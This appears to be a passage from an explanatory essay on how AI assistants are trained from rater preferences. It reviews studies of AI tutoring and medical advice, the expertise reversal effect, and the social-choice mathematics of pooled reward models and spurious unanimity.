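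Other studies are more encouraging. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the difference between the two hint groups was not significant. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a trial with fewer than 200 Harvard physics students in autumn 2023. Students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class and also felt more positive about it, so people can like help that is also good for learning.

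### Help with a task and help with a skill

GPT Base helped the students with the practice problems but failed to prepare them to work alone. The same answer can therefore help someone who needs a result and harm someone who needs to learn a skill, even if both know equally little.

Bastani and colleagues cite three earlier studies of skilled work with AI, in which the weakest performers gained the most. In their own study, AI also narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice, but not in the exam. If the same happens at work, a novice employee may perform much more like an experienced one while using an assistant, without gaining the same skill. That may be fine for tasks the employee will always do with AI, but it is more worrying when somebody has to catch the AI's mistakes. The researchers point to aviation, where the US regulator advised pilots to rely less on autopilot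 so that they would keep their skills.

### Medical decisions

People can also fail to benefit from an answer that is correct. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial, run from August to October 2024, in which 1,298 UK adults imagined themselves in written medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

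Given the full scenario directly, the three models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times higher.

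Bean and colleagues traced part of the loss to what people told the models. In 16 of 30 conversations they read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

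The rest of the loss came after the model had answered. A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, but users named one in their final answers only about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so users were hardly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random. One user explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

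This experiment measured decisions rather than preferences, but it shows that people can struggle to tell good suggestions from bad ones. If they cannot do so when deciding whether to call an ambulance, their votes for one answer over another are unlikely to be a good measure of accuracy. The experiment also shows a weakness in rating answers only for accuracy. An expert could approve a list of three possible conditions that does not help a layperson, because the expert already knows which one to worry about.

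Experts don't always benefit from an AI's help either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. In another study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. Checking an answer requires both knowledge and a sense of when to trust the machine over oneself, and medical training may not teach the latter.

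### When guidance stops helping

The experiments so far tested whether people benefit from help, but not whether beginners and more advanced people need different help. Educational psychologists have studied this for decades as the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners becomes useless or harmful to people who know more. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains the effect through working memory, the limited amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Strong guidance keeps beginners from being overwhelmed, but more knowledgeable learners may learn better without it.

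A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, summarised in Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with more support, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did 0.428 better with less. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with strong support would outscore about 69 per cent of beginners with weak support, and the average advanced learner with weak support would outscore about 67 per cent of advanced learners with strong support.

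These figures imply that adding support would raise the average score by only about 0.04 standard deviations in a group with equal numbers of beginners and advanced learners. This average hides considerable effects on both groups, in opposite directions. This is the best evidence here that the most beneficial response depends on what a person already knows, regardless of what they like.

The effect does not transfer directly to chatbots, though. The studies were about lessons, where students often have to sit through explanations that a reader could skip. The pharmacist loses only a few seconds on a paragraph about the dose. The advanced students in the studies were also not professionals, and the effect was weaker in languages and the humanities. The meta-analysis measured learning, which may not be what the pharmacist wants from a quick question.

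The effect also seems to conflict with the Turkish experiment, in which the chatbot that revealed the most did not help beginners. This is probably because support helps people who work through it. A student can learn from a full solution by studying each step, but not by copying the last line.

All the chatbot experiments described here used models from 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes and may ask patients better questions. But copying a correct solution teaches no more than copying a wrong one, so greater accuracy alone would not have fixed the problem in Turkey. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the model version made no significant difference to learning. But it mentions only ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect of the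 much larger improvements since.

### When a novice's preference misleads

A novice's preference is a poor guide to what helps them when they can't or won't check the important part of an answer, and the consequences come too late to change their opinion of it. For example, a novice may be unable to tell a wrong dose of a medicine from a right one. A student feels relieved as soon as an exercise is finished, but discovers what they didn't learn only in the exam, if at all. The risk is greatest when the feature that pleases the user is also the one that harms them, as when a complete solution saves a student effort by removing the practice.

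Novices give much more reliable ratings once they have seen the result. Someone who asks how to stop a tap dripping will soon know whether the advice worked, so their rating afterwards is good evidence even if they know nothing about plumbing. Novices are also the best judges of some qualities from the start, such as whether an answer is easy to understand. A pharmacist can confirm that an answer is correct but may badly misjudge whether a worried parent can follow it well enough to use it. Developers therefore need novices among the raters, but should ask them what they understood and what happened next, as well as which answer they preferred.

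### The charge of paternalism

A developer could give less weight to what novices like and more to expert judgement or measured results. Critics could reasonably call this paternalistic, because it replaces a person's own idea of what is good for them with somebody else's. Coyne has a related worry about extension, which leaves decisions to a few designers whom nobody chose.

The charge is strong when a person's aims are uncertain. A student who asks for a full solution may have decided, perhaps rightly, that the exercise is not worth an hour. GPT Tutor had instructions never to give the solution, so that student could not get it by asking. A school can defend this rule because its students are there to learn and its teachers already set similar limits. But an adult who asks a general assistant to solve an equation has not given the developer authority over their education.

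The charge of paternalism is much weaker when the user's aim is clear and only a fact is in dispute. The parent wants the teenager to be safe, so an assistant that gives the right dose serves that aim, even if the parent would have voted for a more reassuring answer with the wrong dose. If this interferes with the parent's choice at all, philosophers call it soft paternalism, and most find it easier to accept than overruling an informed choice. But the argument applies only to facts. The pharmacist's knowledge of doses gives no special right to decide whether relief from a mild fever is worth a small risk.

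Following the raters' votes also has this problem, because it imposes the majority's taste on people who never voted. It is often better to help people choose well than to override their choice. A developer could tell students that others who practised with full solutions did worse in the exam, and then let them decide. Raters could consult a table of safe doses when they compare answers about medicines. Dandekar and colleagues similarly recommend teaching their raters about the agent's limitations before asking for their preferences.

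This works less well for the sceptic, who may dismiss both the table and the authority that issued it. Explaining why the limit exists might work better. If the sceptic still prefers an answer that ignores the limit, the developer can respect their right to refuse the advice without training the assistant to give a different dose.

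## What averaging computes, and when it serves nobody

Suppose people always choose the answer that helps them most, so the problems in the last section don't arise. A single assistant could still serve its users badly, because training has to combine conflicting choices.

An assistant could give a plain, technical or middle answer to the question about ibuprofen and paracetamol. The plain answer is a yes with the doses, the technical one lists the exceptions in a pharmacist's vocabulary, and the middle one includes some of each. The table shows illustrative values for each answer, from 0 (no benefit) to 1 (the most benefit a user could get). Real differences would probably be smaller.

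| Answer | Value to a novice | Value to an expert | Mean value if a share p of users are novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | p |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Technical | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |

### The answer with the highest mean

The middle answer has the highest mean only if 0.6 is greater than both p and 1 − p, so novices must make up between 40 and 60 per cent of users. Outside that range, the larger group's favourite has the highest mean. If 70 per cent of users are novices, for example, the plain answer has a mean of 0.7, because it is the best possible answer for every novice but worth nothing to any expert.

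A developer who maximises the mean can therefore fail people in two ways. If the groups are similar in size, everyone gets a compromise answer that is best for nobody; otherwise, the assistant serves the majority perfectly and the minority not at all. Step 4 of the argument, that a single assistant gives people answers that are best for none of them, describes only the first case.

If the middle answer is worth m to everyone instead of 0.6, it has the highest mean when m is greater than the larger group's share of users. That share is always at least half, so averaging selects the compromise only if it gives everyone more than half of what they could have had. With two groups, a compromise is the milder failure because each user loses 1 − m, which is less than 0.5, while under majority rule each member of the minority loses 1.

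With more groups, the compromise can be much worse. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, and each has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to its own members and 0 to everyone else. Each favourite has a mean of 0.1, so an answer worth 0.11 to everybody would have the highest mean, even though every user could get 1 from their group's favourite. The claim that one assistant serves nobody is strongest when there are many kinds of user and an answer written for one is nearly useless to the rest. That is unlikely for most factual questions, given the evidence from Copilot that novices are often satisfied with expert-level answers.

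An assistant could also choose at random between the plain and technical answers. If it gave them equally often, each group would get 0.5 on average, which is better than a middle answer worth 0.3. But choosing at random never achieves a higher mean than always giving the best single answer, and a parent who asks once would get an answer worth either 1 or 0.

### What pooled training ranks by

Developers cannot see these values, so they usually fit a single Bradley–Terry model to all the raters' comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the resulting scores rank answers by Borda score, the share of comparisons an answer wins against the other candidates across all raters. This ranking can differ from their ranking by mean value.

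The proof is short. If the model predicts that an answer wins less often than it really does, raising its score improves the fit to the raters' choices. At the best fit, the two rates are equal for every answer y:

average over candidates z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = Borda score of y

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher r. (An answer's comparison with itself counts as a draw, which does not affect the order.) *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry found it independently.

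The result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are less flexible, because changing the score of one answer also changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Pooled training in practice may therefore do worse than the Borda score suggests.

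To see how the Borda score differs from the mean, suppose that 55 per cent of raters are novices, and that each rater's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with an added factor, b. The probability of picking answer A over answer B is then

1 / (1 + exp(−b × (value of A − value of B)))

The number b sets how reliably raters pick the answer they value more. At b = 0 they choose at random, and when b is large they almost always pick that answer. The results for the three medicine answers follow.

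| Answer | Mean value | Borda score, b = 1 | Borda score, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.55 | 0.506 | 0.546 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.523 | 0.508 |
| Technical | 0.45 | 0.471 | 0.447 |

At b = 1, pooled training selects the answer with the highest mean. At b = 10, it selects the plain answer instead. The change happens at about b = 5.6, so in this example more reliable raters lead to a worse result.

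### Why strong preferences count for too little

A vote records which answer a person prefers but hardly shows how strongly. An expert loses 0.6 if the assistant gives the plain answer instead of the middle one, while a novice gains only 0.4. But at b = 10, the expert picks the middle answer 99.8 per cent of the time and the novice picks the plain one 98.2 per cent of the time, so one expert's vote and one novice's almost cancel out, and the larger group wins. At b = 1, the figures are 64.6 and 59.9 per cent, so the expert, who has more to lose, votes more consistently than the novice.

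*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Suppose 70 per cent of users gain 1 from an option and the other 30 per cent lose 10. The mean effect is a loss of 2.3, but at b = 1 the option still wins 51.2 per cent of votes, so pooled training favours it. It would still win if the minority lost 1,000 each.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a general formula for a linear reward model and normally distributed data. The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the raters' preferences, and each rater's weight depends on P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the rater picks a given answer. This product is 0.25 for an undecided rater and about 0.01 for one who is 99 per cent sure. The formula multiplies the weight by the strength of the preference, so as a preference gets stronger, its influence levels off but does not fall to zero. They therefore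 go too far in concluding that training ignores the people who care most or have the most informed opinions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant to help students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so training on average preferences teaches the assistant to mention the grants less. This saves most students a little reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. A warning about kidney disease in the medicine answer could disappear in the same way, because most readers don't need it, even though it is vital for a few.

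But limiting the influence of strong preferences can be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If training fully weighted preferences by their strength, a few people who badly wanted the assistant to reject official medical advice could outvote everyone else.

These examples assume that all raters have the same b, which is doubtful when they differ in expertise. Experts may choose more consistently because they can see the differences between answers. Suppose experts have a b of 10 and novices a b of 1. The technical answer then wins with a Borda score of 0.617, even though experts are in the minority and the technical answer has the lowest mean of the three. Pooled training can therefore favour either a large group or a consistent one. Favouring the consistent group may help if the raters are checking a dose,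 but not if most users need plain language.

### When pooling chooses a compromise

When two groups have opposed preferences and the raters are very reliable, the middle answer wins exactly half of its comparisons no matter how good it is, so the majority's favourite beats it. With three groups, pooling can instead select a compromise that is much too weak.

Suppose that pharmacists, parents and sceptics each make up a third of raters. Each group has its own answer, which is worth 1 to that group and 0 to the others. A fourth answer says only "ask a doctor or pharmacist", and is worth 0.2 to everyone. It has the lowest mean value, since each specialised answer has a mean of 0.33. But at b = 10 it has the highest Borda score, at 0.587 compared with 0.471 for each of the others, because two thirds of raters prefer it to any given specialised answer. If the assistant gives everyone the fourth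 answer, each user gets a value of 0.2, when their own group's answer would have given them 1.

The argument about average preferences predicts this outcome, which does serious harm in this case. But the outcome depends on people preferring the bland answer to one written for somebody else. A real parent would probably get more from the pharmacist's answer than from being told to ask a pharmacist, and if most people preferred the pharmacist's answer, the bland one would lose.

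Shirali and colleagues call this effect "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with summaries. Three types of user all value a medium summary at 1. One type also values a long summary at 4, another values a short one at 4, and the third values neither. The long and short summaries each have a mean value of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one, yet the medium one has the highest Borda score. At b = 1 the margin is tiny, 0.503 to 0.498, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a small difference in scores can greatly change an assistant's answers if the developer lets the policy move far from its starting point. They describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those that some people love and others dislike.

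Shirali and colleagues also found the effect in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with options from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each option. Option C had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it second or third, while D had the highest mean. The mix of opinions is real, but the example is only an illustration, because people don't need a shared answer to a question about their own plans.

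The result also depended on which options the researchers assumed people had compared. A modest change to that mix moved C out of first place. Across 1,519 Pew questions, changing the mix could alter the Borda ranking for 306 and the top option for 136. Most rankings were stable, but the exceptions are a problem for developers because what users need does not depend on which candidates raters happen to see. In the medicine example at b = 6, the plain answer wins if raters see all three answers equally often, but the middle one wins if half of the candidates are technical.

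Language models make this problem more likely because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of one answer can change the other answers' scores, even if nobody's preferences have changed. Some developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training. This replaces Borda with a rule that counts how many other answers each one beats, and discards even more information about how strongly people feel.

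### The sign estimator

Pooled training does find the right order in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by mean value if raters' departures from the mean are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each answer. This condition fails in the medicine example because everybody agrees on the middle answer, while the groups disagree completely about the other two.

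Standard training fits the percentage of raters who chose each answer. The sign estimator, which Aouad and colleagues propose, fits only the order of the answers in each pair and penalizes every mistake equally. It recovers the order of the means under a different condition, that preferences are symmetric: for everyone who values an answer more than average by some amount, somebody else values it less than average by the same amount. Most votes in any pair then go to the answer with the higher mean.

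The team tested this on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to choose either answer in 43,834 pairs, so the researchers could calculate the true average preference and compare each method's estimate with it. The angle between the estimated and true preferences, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 63 degrees with standard training to 41 degrees with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from about 12 per cent to 8 per cent. The sign estimator also did better than a more complicated method that sorted raters into groups.

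These results are encouraging, especially because the simulated preferences were not symmetric. But one language model produced all the preferences, and two simulated people differed on average by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to pick a given answer. Experts and novices may disagree more than that. The sign estimator's advantage did grow when the researchers exaggerated the differences between people.

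The sign estimator would not fix the medicine example, though. With 55 per cent novices and b = 10, about 54 per cent of votes favour the plain answer over the middle one, so the estimator also puts the plain answer first. Preferences are not symmetric here, because 55 per cent of people value the plain answer at 0.45 above its mean value and 45 per cent value it at 0.55 below. If the groups were equal in size, the symmetry condition would hold and the middle answer would win.

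### Why the mean is the usual target

A developer might prefer to protect whoever is worst off instead of raising the mean. In the medicine example, this rule would always favour the middle answer, because each of the other two is useless to somebody. Shirali and colleagues prove that comparisons don't contain enough information to apply such a rule. Under mild assumptions, only a weighted average of the groups' values ranks the answers the same way for every set of values that fits the data.

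Comparisons reveal only the differences between values. If we add 2 to the value experts place on each answer, the three answers are worth 2, 2.6 and 3 to them. No expert would choose differently, so the data would be identical. But the worst-off user would now always be a novice, so a rule that protects the worst-off would switch from the middle answer to the plain one. The ranking by mean would stay the same, because every answer's mean would rise by the same amount.

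Shirali and colleagues treat equal weight for each user as the natural choice, but acknowledge that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. Their proof is about what we can learn from comparisons and does not settle what is fair. A developer who measured benefit on a common scale, such as exam marks, could still choose to protect the worst-off.

Finding the mean requires information about raters. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always learn the ranking by mean value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. If 54 per cent of votes favour the plain answer over the middle one, the other voters might hardly care or might be losing something important, and the totals could be the same in either case.

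Suppose instead that the developer knows which raters are novices and which are experts, and asks one of each to judge every pair. The odds that a rater picks plain over middle are exp(0.4b) for a novice and exp(−0.6b) for an expert. Among the pairs where the two raters agree, the odds that they both picked the plain answer are the product of these odds, exp(−0.2b). This is less than 1, so they agree on the middle answer more often, which is correct because it has the higher mean when the groups are equal in size. Multiplying the odds adds the two groups' values, which a simple vote does not do.

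The drawback is that the method uses only the cases where everyone agrees. At b = 10, the novice and the expert would agree on this pair only about 2 per cent of the time, and the developer would have to discard the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types of user, any method that trains the policy directly on comparisons must waste data this way to find the best policy reliably. A developer can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, but this costs more.

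In a test with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text, an ordinary pooled reward model ordered 89.6 per cent of pairs correctly by mean value. Training on choices that users agreed on raised this to 93.9 per cent. For direct preference optimisation, the figure rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. The pooled model was already quite accurate, but these percentages do not show how much value users lost in the pairs it ordered wrongly.

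It is less clear how much a developer needs to know about each rater. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of user types, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that have opposite rankings by mean value but produce identical data when each person repeats a comparison a fixed number of times. Asking the same people more often may therefore not be enough. A developer who knows every rater's type still needs to know how common each type is among users, because the mix among raters may be very different.

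### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as distortion, which is the highest mean value any policy could achieve divided by the mean value the trained policy achieves. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 2 means that the mean value is half of what it could have been. Values run from 0 to 1, all raters share the same b, and the number of raters is unlimited.

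If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a ratio better than

(b / 2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b))

This factor is about 1.08 at b = 1 and 5.0 at b = 10. To see where the loss comes from, suppose that 31.6 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. At b = 10, raters split evenly on every pair, because a large minority with a strong preference balances a majority with a weak one. The special answer has a mean of 0.316 and the others have a mean of 0.068, but nothing in the data distinguishes them. Any method must therefore choose arbitrarily, and with many answers it will usually pick one of the others and lose a factor of 4.6. The factor gets close to 5 if the majority's preference is made weaker and the minority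 smaller to match.

Ordinary pooled training has a weaker guarantee. If it doesn't include the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point, the worst-case ratio is at most the square of the formula above, or about 1.17 at b = 1 and 25 at b = 10. For large b, the worst-case ratio is at least roughly b. Gölz and colleagues show that another way of combining comparisons achieves the best possible guarantee.

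With the penalty, the worst case for ordinary training is much worse and grows exponentially with b. In the example used to prove this, raters mostly compare two answers with a popular third one, and almost never with each other. The reward model learns how each does against the popular answer but ranks the two in the wrong order. The starting model hardly ever produces the popular answer, and the penalty stops training from changing that, so the policy has to choose between the two misranked answers. If the developer does not draw the two answers in each comparison independently, the ratio can have no upper limit.

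It is unclear how far this applies to real assistants. The example requires raters to see a very different mix of answers from the one the starting model produces. But InstructGPT's raters ranked the model's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case is when the two mixes are the same. They do apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The top model there could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, which could make the problem worse.

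All these bounds describe the worst case. In the medicine example at b = 10, pooled training achieves a mean of 0.55 when 0.60 is possible, a ratio of only 1.09. The bounds also depend heavily on b, which is hard to estimate from anonymous votes because careless raters and real disagreement can produce the same data. The bounds show that pooled training has no strong guarantee of serving users well on average, but not that it usually serves them badly.

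### In defence of the mean

If an assistant cannot tell its users apart, choosing the answer with the highest average value to them is arguably the best it can do. A user who did not know whether they would be a novice or an expert, and cared only about their expected benefit, would choose the same rule. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two answers, where each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats all users alike averages 0.5, while one that can choose according to each user's type can average 1.

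In the medicine example with 55 per cent novices and b = 10, users get 0.55 on average from pooled training, but would get 1 if everyone received their own best answer. A better way of combining the votes than averaging would recover only 0.05 of the 0.45 difference. The other 0.40 is lost because the assistant doesn't know which kind of user is asking and gives everyone the same answer.

The defence is also stronger over many requests than over one. A pharmacist who gets too simple an answer about ibuprofen may benefit from the same preference for plain language when asking about tax. Since most people are novices on most subjects, their gains on some questions could partly offset their losses on others. But the pharmacist may ask about medicines all day at work and about tax once a year. The sceptic may also be in the minority on every question where official advice matters, and so lose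 each time.

Brodkey and colleagues studied how raising the average affects different groups, using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person and trained two pooled methods on the results, neither of which was the standard Bradley–Terry kind. Compared with serving the coffees at random, both methods raised the average value overall but lowered it for several of the groups examined. These groups included ones defined by age, gender and expertise in coffee.

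For each group, the researchers divided the value the group would have got from its best fixed mix of coffees by the value it actually got. In the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.28 and 1.25 for the two pooled methods, compared with only 1.12 for random serving. A method that used each person's group memberships lowered the ratio to 1.08. The researchers had chosen some groups because their tastes differed from the average, so the figures do not show how often training on an average leaves a group worse off.

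A second study was closer to the medicine question. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people with different ages, education, technical backgrounds and tastes in writing. The ratio for the worst-off group was 1.36 and 1.35 with the pooled methods and 1.74 with random answers, so this time pooled training helped even that group. This was partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong and hardly any of the simulated people preferred them. The group could still have got about 35 per cent more value from the mix of answers that suited it best.

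## Agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs

The failures in the last section all began with raters who disagreed. Combining preferences can also go wrong when everyone prefers the same answer. Under the Pareto principle, a standard rule in economics, a group should prefer one option to another if every member does. But people sometimes agree on a choice only because they believe incompatible things, and acting on their agreement can then leave them worse off.

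### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight to the death at dawn, although either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5. Suppose that each is 90 per cent sure he will win. The expected value of fighting, for each man, is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

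This is better than 0, so both want to fight.

The two men cannot both be right, because their chances of winning must add up to 100 per cent, not 180. If q is the true probability that the first man wins, fighting is worth 6q − 5 to him and 1 − 6q to his opponent. These values always sum to −4. The first man should fight only if q is above 5/6, and the second only if it is below 1/6, so no single belief about the duel would make both men want to fight. If they are equally good shots, each can expect −2.

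The two men also want opposite things, since the best outcome for one is the worst for the other. Their conflicting beliefs and values cancel out, so they agree. Economists call this spurious unanimity. The term used here is spurious agreement, meaning agreement on a choice that rests on incompatible beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's shared wish to fight is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that society should stop it.

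*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015; written in 1997) gives another example, in which two people rank two outcomes in opposite orders. One thinks an event will probably happen, and the other thinks it probably won't. Both will favour an option that produces the first person's preferred outcome if the event happens and the second person's if it doesn't. Under the standard theory of rational choice, any difference in beliefs is enough to create infinitely many cases like this. However, the theory covers every conceivable option, so the result does not show how often spurious agreement arises among the options people actually face.

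### An impossibility theorem

Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved that spurious agreement is an obstacle to combining preferences in general. The theorem starts from individuals who each have a belief P, which gives every possible state of the world a probability, and values U, which give every outcome a number. Person i ranks an option a by its expected value:

Eᵢ(a) = sum over states s of Pᵢ(s) × Uᵢ(outcome of a in state s)

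The theorem also assumes that the group is rational in the same way, with one belief P₀ and one set of values U₀. Finally, it assumes that the group respects unanimity: if Eᵢ(a) > Eᵢ(b) for every person i, then E₀(a) > E₀(b).

If people differ enough in both beliefs and values, only a kind of dictatorship can satisfy all these assumptions. As Brandl (2020) summarises the result in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, the group's preferences must match those of one member unless everyone has the same beliefs or everyone has the same values. A stronger version of unanimity also requires the group to side with anyone who prefers an option when nobody else objects to it. No rule, not even dictatorship, can then satisfy the assumptions.

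The reason is fairly simple for two people. By an argument that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, a group that respects unanimity must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' expected values, w₁E₁ + w₂E₂. In state s, an outcome x therefore adds this much to the group's total:

w₁ × P₁(s) × U₁(x) + w₂ × P₂(s) × U₂(x)

But a group with one belief and one set of values must value outcome x in state s at P₀(s) × U₀(x). The two expressions can match in every state only if the ratio of w₁P₁(s) to w₂P₂(s) is constant. This requires the two people to have the same beliefs, or one of them to have zero weight, which makes the other a dictator. The stronger version of unanimity rules out zero weights, so it leaves no solution when beliefs differ.

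Suppose the state in the duel is which man is the quicker shot, and each man has a weight of 1. If the first man is quicker, the group has to value his survival and his opponent's death at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, which is better than no duel. If the second man is quicker, the group has to value the same outcome at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4, which is far worse, so no single set of values can meet both requirements.

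One of the assumptions therefore has to be dropped. Mongin reports that most writers keep the group's rationality and give up full respect for unanimity. The theorem does not apply directly to pooled training, because a reward model produces only a score and has no separate beliefs and values. But it shows why preferences are hard to combine when each one mixes a belief with a value.

### Mongin's case against spurious agreement

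Mongin also has a more direct argument, which does not assume that the group is rational in this sense. It concerns an observer who has to judge options on the group's behalf, and it has three premises:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. The observer may draw only on people's preferences and on their reasons for them.

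The observer's reasons can therefore come only from people's own reasons. When those conflict, the observer cannot accept them all and has no principle for choosing between them, so spurious agreement on an option neither obliges the observer to favour that option nor counts against it.

Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-modernising neighbour. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of the poor country agree to it. Some of them want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. They all support the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement should count for nothing because it depends on two incompatible forecasts.

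Critics are most likely to reject the second premise, perhaps on the grounds that a shared wish deserves respect whatever the reasons for it. Mongin replies that this confuses preferences with democratic decisions, which are legitimate because citizens have a right to make them. Spurious agreement may be awkward for democracy, but Mongin doubts that it undermines that right. Coyne draws a similar distinction between raters who supply evidence and raters who have authority. Mongin's argument is a serious problem for treating raters' choices as evidence of which answer is better. It is much less of a problem for a representative panel with a right to settle the matter, or for the agreed role standards that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends instead of combining preferences.

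However, the argument seems to apply too widely. Mongin also applies it to a case where everyone knows the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group welcomes the first effect enough to put up with the second, and the other group does the reverse. Mongin still thinks their agreement does not bind the observer. But nobody is mistaken, and both groups will get what they expect, so it is hard to see why an observer should hesitate to accept their agreement.

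Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make a more convincing distinction. They accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, but not trade based on incompatible beliefs, because it suggests that somebody has made a mistake. If a pharmacist likes a short answer because it saves time and a parent likes it because it is easy to remember, their agreement is acceptable by this standard.

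### Respecting only some agreements

Several economists have tried to keep as much of the Pareto principle as they can. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only to options whose outcomes have the same probabilities in everyone's eyes. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when

U₀ = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ and P₀ = v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ

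where the weights v add up to 1. The group therefore combines values with values and beliefs with beliefs, and forms its preferences only afterwards. In the duel, equal weights give each man a 50 per cent chance of winning and a total value of −4, so the group prefers that they don't fight. The theorem leaves the weights open, and without further conditions some could even be negative. Brandl uses a longer list of conditions to fix them. Everyone's beliefs then count equally, and the group rescales each person's values to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up.

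Other repairs restrict unanimity differently. *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) includes a version that applies where people have the same values, even if their beliefs differ. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. The no-betting condition of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler requires that everyone prefer the option and that some single belief, if they all held it, would justify all their preferences. The duel fails this test because no value of q makes both men want to fight.

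These repairs can give conflicting results. In an example from Danan and colleagues, a country is deciding whether to install an expensive device to protect its fish. The device will save the stocks if the sea warms by three degrees or more, but will reduce the catch if it warms by less. The fishing industry expects at least four degrees and wants the device. The technology industry expects only two, but also wants the device because the project is an investment in its product.

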